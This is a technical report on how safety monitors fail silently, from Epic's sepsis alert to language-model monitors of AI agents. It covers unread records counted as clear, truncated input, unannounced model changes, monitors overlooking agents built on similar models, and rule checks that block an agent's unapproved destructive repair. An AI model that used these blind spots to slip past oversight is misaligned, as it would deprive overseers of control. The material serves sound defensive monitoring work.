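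### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US medical-records company, released a program that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the program.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With a score of 6 or higher counted as an alert, the program missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It produced alerts for 18% of all stays, and about 88% of those alerts were false. Checking whether the program was running, or whether alerts were arriving, would not have revealed the missed cases.

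Missed cases were common enough that a small audit could have revealed the problem much earlier. The program gave no alert in 31,484 stays, and about one in 18 of those involved sepsis. A hospital that reviewed 59 of them at random would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missed case. With 200, it could have expected to find about 11.

The program may never have been as good as its users thought, so this was probably not a case of drift. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset from when clinicians intervened. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it) of 76% to 83%. The Michigan researchers got 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,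 said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that examined the scores of 77,000 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the program's accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the program's inputs reflected what clinicians already thought. The original program used antibiotic orders as an input. An alarm that sounds mainly after a doctor suspects sepsis is a poor backup because it adds little protection when the doctor has missed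 it.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. The new version also uses the current international definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its area under the curve was between 82% and 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. It still performed well when the researchers used only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which suggests that it depends on those signs much less than the original did. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

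The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its neighbor's setting could miss far more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

The program also has a gap at the start of each visit. Because scores from the first hour are unreliable if the patient has no blood count yet, Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria during that gap, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the calculation. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%. Disregarding an unreliable score is better than trusting it, but nurses need to know that the lack of an alert during this time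 doesn't mean a patient is free of sepsis.

The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis only if someone had taken a culture and given antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, this left out any patient who was never treated for sepsis. Both the clinicians and the program may have missed these patients, and a backup is supposed to protect them. Because treatment records can't reveal them, a hospital that wants to know how many there are would have to ask physicians to read the charts of randomly chosen patients who had neither an alert nor treatment.

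## Backing up a language model that works as a monitor

A language model, a program that reads and writes text, can monitor records too varied to check with a fixed limit or a statistical score. The records often come from an *AI agent*, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as changing code or answering customers. The monitor reads what the agent did and flags anything a person should see.

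*Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes one such monitor. As another model reasons through a problem, the monitor receives each step, along with the earlier steps and a list of nine error types. It returns a fixed form that marks the step as safe or unsafe and gives the error type, its location, a confidence score and an explanation. The system stops the other model if the monitor marks the step unsafe, and otherwise lets it continue.

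In a system built this way, the designers have to decide what "otherwise" covers. It should cover only steps that the monitor read and found nothing wrong with. If the designers are careless, it will also cover steps for which the monitor returned no usable output.

### Failures that look like "nothing found"

The monitor may return a complete, correctly formatted answer that is wrong. Format checks will not catch this, so people have to plant known hazards and audit records the monitor has cleared, as they would for any learned detector.

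The monitor may also return no usable answer, because a language model can refuse a request, run out of time or reply in a form that the receiving program cannot read. *BELLS-O* (2026) compared 47 configurations of systems that screen text for harmful content. In 15 of them, the provider's own filter blocked some requests or some replies contained no readable verdict. The study counted blocks as findings of harm and left the unreadable replies out of its detection rates. Leaving them out is reasonable in a comparison, but a working monitor must account for every record.

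A small programming error can leave a record labeled "clear" when the model never read it. This happens, for example, if the program labels every record "clear" at the start and changes the label only when the model reports a hazard. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which examines damage done by AI agents, reports a similar weakness in its own test software, which would have labeled an empty list of runs "clean" by default. The researchers found this before it affected any results and added a check.

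Another program may cut the text before the model sees it. If hazards are equally likely to appear anywhere in a 50,000-word record, a monitor that receives only the first 20,000 words will miss 60% of them on average, even if it judges everything it reads correctly. To detect such cuts, operators can put a random code at the end of each record and require the monitor to return it. A correct code shows that the end of the right record arrived, though not that the middle did. Splitting long records into overlapping pieces also helps, but the monitor may then miss a hazard that only shows when two distant passages are read together.

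The provider may change the model without telling anyone. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently, with no announced update. Reports on a developer forum revealed the change after about a week, and no monitoring alert had sounded. It is hard to know how common such changes are. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) looked for reports of faulty model behavior that were specific, verifiable and explained, and found none that met all three conditions.

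A site can protect itself by running the same known cases through the monitor every day and comparing the results. The test has to run on the model that does the monitoring. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) reports a weekly health check that passed for three months while testing the last spare model in a chain instead of the main one.

### Counting "no verdict" separately

Suppose a monitor handles 100,000 records a day, of which one in 10,000 is hazardous, and returns no usable answer for 0.5% of all records, or 500 a day. If the program counts those 500 as clear, an average of 500 × 1/10,000, or 0.05, hazards a day pass unchecked. That is one every 20 days, while the screen shows that the monitor has checked everything.

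The calculation assumes that hazardous records cause errors no more often than ordinary ones. If they cause errors ten times as often, perhaps because they tend to be longer, one hazardous record passes unchecked every two days. About 4,200 records arrive in an hour, so a one-hour outage of the model would leave an expected 0.42 hazards unchecked, more than in eight ordinary days.

The program should give every record one of three results: flagged, clear or no verdict. Only a complete reply that explicitly clears the record should count as clear. The program can retry the records with no verdict. If there are 500 of these a day and nine retries in ten succeed, 50 will remain. A person who spends two minutes on each can read those 50 in an hour and 40 minutes, while reading all 500 would take nearly 17 hours.

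The "no verdict" count also needs its own monitor-failure alert. In this example, the count normally rises by three or four every ten minutes, but it would rise by nearly 700 during an outage. An alert at 20 would detect the outage quickly and rarely go off by chance, unless errors tend to come in groups. If the whole program stalls, it will produce no results to count, so a separate program should compare the number of records that arrived with the total of the three results. An end-to-end heartbeat should also test the route to the person on duty.

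Engineers should also count missing answers separately from wrong ones when measuring performance. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. On one task, the program written by the model Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 cases correctly and timed out on the other six. Counting the timeouts as wrong judgments might lead engineers to rewrite the program's rules instead of finding out why it did not finish.

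Some systems stop the work if the monitor gives no verdict. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for confidential data in programmers' requests before they reach a coding agent. The filter blocks a request if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, fails or returns an unclear answer, because a leak is irreversible, whereas a needless block only inconveniences a programmer. This suits a monitor that acts before the agent does. A monitor that reads records afterward is too late to block anything, so it should send unread records to a person.

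Fixing the default value is easy, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers, which are a larger problem. If the monitor in the example misses 10% of the hazards it reads, it lets through about one a day, 20 times as many as the default value did.

### What two incident collections can show

Bajaj uses the term *evaluation blindness* for a failure in which every available measurement looks normal. Of the 50 incidents in the study, 14 were composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymized company failures, and the other 36 came from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings and press reports. Bajaj classified 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert sounded and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

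The figure is weaker evidence than its precision suggests. A second engineer labeled the type of failure in 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but that agreement does not cover whether the failures were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of evaluation, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and was not an AI system.

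Bajaj also did not measure how often language-model monitors fail. In one incident, a lawyer filed a brief with six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. That incident had no monitor to fail, because nobody had checked the cases against a legal database. The collection shows that ordinary monitoring can miss serious failures, but the 53% figure should not be used in a reliability calculation.

Pandey and Singh studied *gateways*, programs that pass requests to language models from several companies and can switch to another company's model when one service fails. They searched public bug reports for three gateways and ran their own stress tests. Their catalog has only five entries, two of them for silent failures, which is too few to support a general claim about which failures are most severe, but it does explain how such failures happen.

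One silent failure occurred in the researchers' own test setup, where simultaneous conversations shared a single store of past messages. With five conversations at a time, the model almost always received the right history after a switch. With 100, messages from different conversations got mixed together, and the score for preserving history fell to about 28%. Every request still returned the standard success code. A monitor behind such a gateway could give a sensible verdict on the wrong record. The researchers noticed the problem only because they were measuring whether the conversations still made sense.

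### An observer with silent failures of its own

Wu runs a system of language-model agents that write daily digests and analyses. In earlier work, Wu found that a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the system's silent failures, while thousands of automated tests passed. In one case, the system turned a captured error page into a fluent analysis of a "platform crisis".

Wu built an observer to look for such failures. Five fixed rules check each document for signs such as error codes in the text or repeated filler. If a rule fires, a language model reads the document and must quote its evidence word for word. The program searches the document for each quotation and discards any it can't find. If none remains, the program records the document as clean, even if the model reported a failure. This keeps invented quotations from counting as evidence but misses some failures. Recording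 these cases as "no verdict" would keep them visible.

The rules caught all six known failures in a test set and gave no false alarms on four sound documents, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. Since the language model reads a document only after a rule fires, it would never have read those four. Sixteen of the 24 past incidents that Wu labeled, such as a program stopping, had left nothing in the text for any reader to notice.

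Before examining data from live use, Wu wrote down rules for analyzing it, including that a quiet period must not count as a success. In 12 days of live operation, the observer flagged nothing, and the language model was never called. Wu therefore reported the observer's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, as undefined. The observer had still flagged nothing by October 5, 2026, about eight weeks later. This could mean that there were no problems to find or that the observer cannot detect them.

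The observer also had ten silent failures of its own during the study, including these:

- For five days it read three disabled jobs instead of the live ones, while its log recorded success.
- It read only the first 2,000 characters of a sound document, then reported that the document was cut off.
- On its first day in live mode, reports stated that its verdicts affected quality scores, but the scores were the same as before.
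- If it could not save its daily report, it still recorded its status as "ok".
- Its list of failure codes was out of date, so it would have recorded a day on which every job failed as a day without serious problems.

People found all of these by reading the observer's output skeptically or by auditing its code, and the observer's ordinary operation exposed none of them. After the study, Wu found an eleventh, in which the observer read only the last section from any source that ran several times a day.

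Later audits examined what each check in the wider system would report if the thing it checked had already failed. A scan for leaked passwords reported "no leaks" both when it found none and when it could not run. Another program counted two measurements as passing although nobody had taken them. Both were further cases of the default-value error, in programs that contained no language model.

Wu's account covers one system. Wu and an AI coding assistant built the observer, labeled the incidents and drafted the paper, so no one independent judged the results. That weakens the evidence that the observer works more than the evidence that it failed, since its builders had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

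### How often models make the same mistake

A second language model may repeat the first one's mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Several studies have measured how often this happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

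Shared errors can make a model too lenient when it judges a similar one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge others' answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across the nine judges, similar models got higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor may therefore overlook an agent's mistakes if the two use similar models.

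Adding more models helps little if they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* models have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to a panel of 21 judges that labeled product data and got 2.6 votes.

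Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of responses and asked which was better. On 400 pairs from a standard test, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading models, including these three, and those of small, freely available models was only 0.07.

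If two models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)). The table uses this formula to show roughly what a second model adds on 1,000 pairs, of which the first model gets 80 wrong.

| Second model | First model's errors it catches | Errors both make | Correct answers it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
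| Equally accurate, independent errors | 74 | 6 | 74 |
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| Small model, wrong 34% of the time, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 36 | 304 |

Another leading model would catch 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent. The small model would catch more, but it would also dispute nearly a third of the correct answers. Low correlation alone does not make a good backup, since even a coin toss would catch 40 errors.

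If missed hazards followed the same pattern, a second leading model would cut the misses in the earlier example from one a day to 0.6 a day, rather than to 0.08. The second model may be worth paying for if either model can raise the alarm.

The real overlap could be smaller, because some supposed errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found such mistakes where nearly all of 37 models agreed on a "wrong" answer. They matter most for accurate models, where they make up a larger share of the apparent errors. If 2% of the answers in the key were wrong, two models with a measured error rate of 8% would show a correlation of about 0.2 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed their result, but they report this for the small models. None of these studies tested models on monitoring.

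The evidence is mixed on whether using a different supplier for the backup helps. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, whereas Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same company and those from different companies. A separate supplier is still useful because one outage is less likely to stop both models. The backup should also have its own instructions, gateway and program for preparing the text, since two models that receive the same shortened record will both miss whatever was cut.

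### Checks that do not rely on a model's judgment

A check can rule out some hazards however often the model is wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks according to plans from GPT-4. A separate program approves a plan only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot never carries out an invalid one.

The facts that such a check uses must also come from outside the model. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent that responds to computer incidents. The model proposes each action, but fixed rules allow a destructive repair only after ordinary software verifies that it has a valid, recent approval. Across four trial runs, the rules blocked the repair when approval was missing or out of date. The paper does not present these few runs as a statistical test, but they illustrate the design.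 A rule that relied on the model's own statement that someone had approved the repair would fail whenever that statement was wrong.

Other checks of this kind limit spending or deletions, or compare what an agent reported with what the database now contains. These checks can also be wrong, especially if a language model wrote them. In *VerifierBench*, a checking program written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all nine correct results on one task because it expected structured data and received a plain user name. Wu tests each rule by disabling it and confirming that a known failure then gets through. If the failure is still caught, something other than that rule is catching it. Wu adopted this practice in a system where 67 checks had once run empty commands for months.

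Fixed rules cover only hazards that somebody can state in advance. A limit on deletions will stop an agent from emptying a database, but not from writing a misleading summary of it. The site needs a language model, a human reader or both to catch the summary. Wu treats the observer as one layer among several and still has a person read the output for half an hour each week. The observer rechecks the known kinds of failure every day, so that person can concentrate on new ones.
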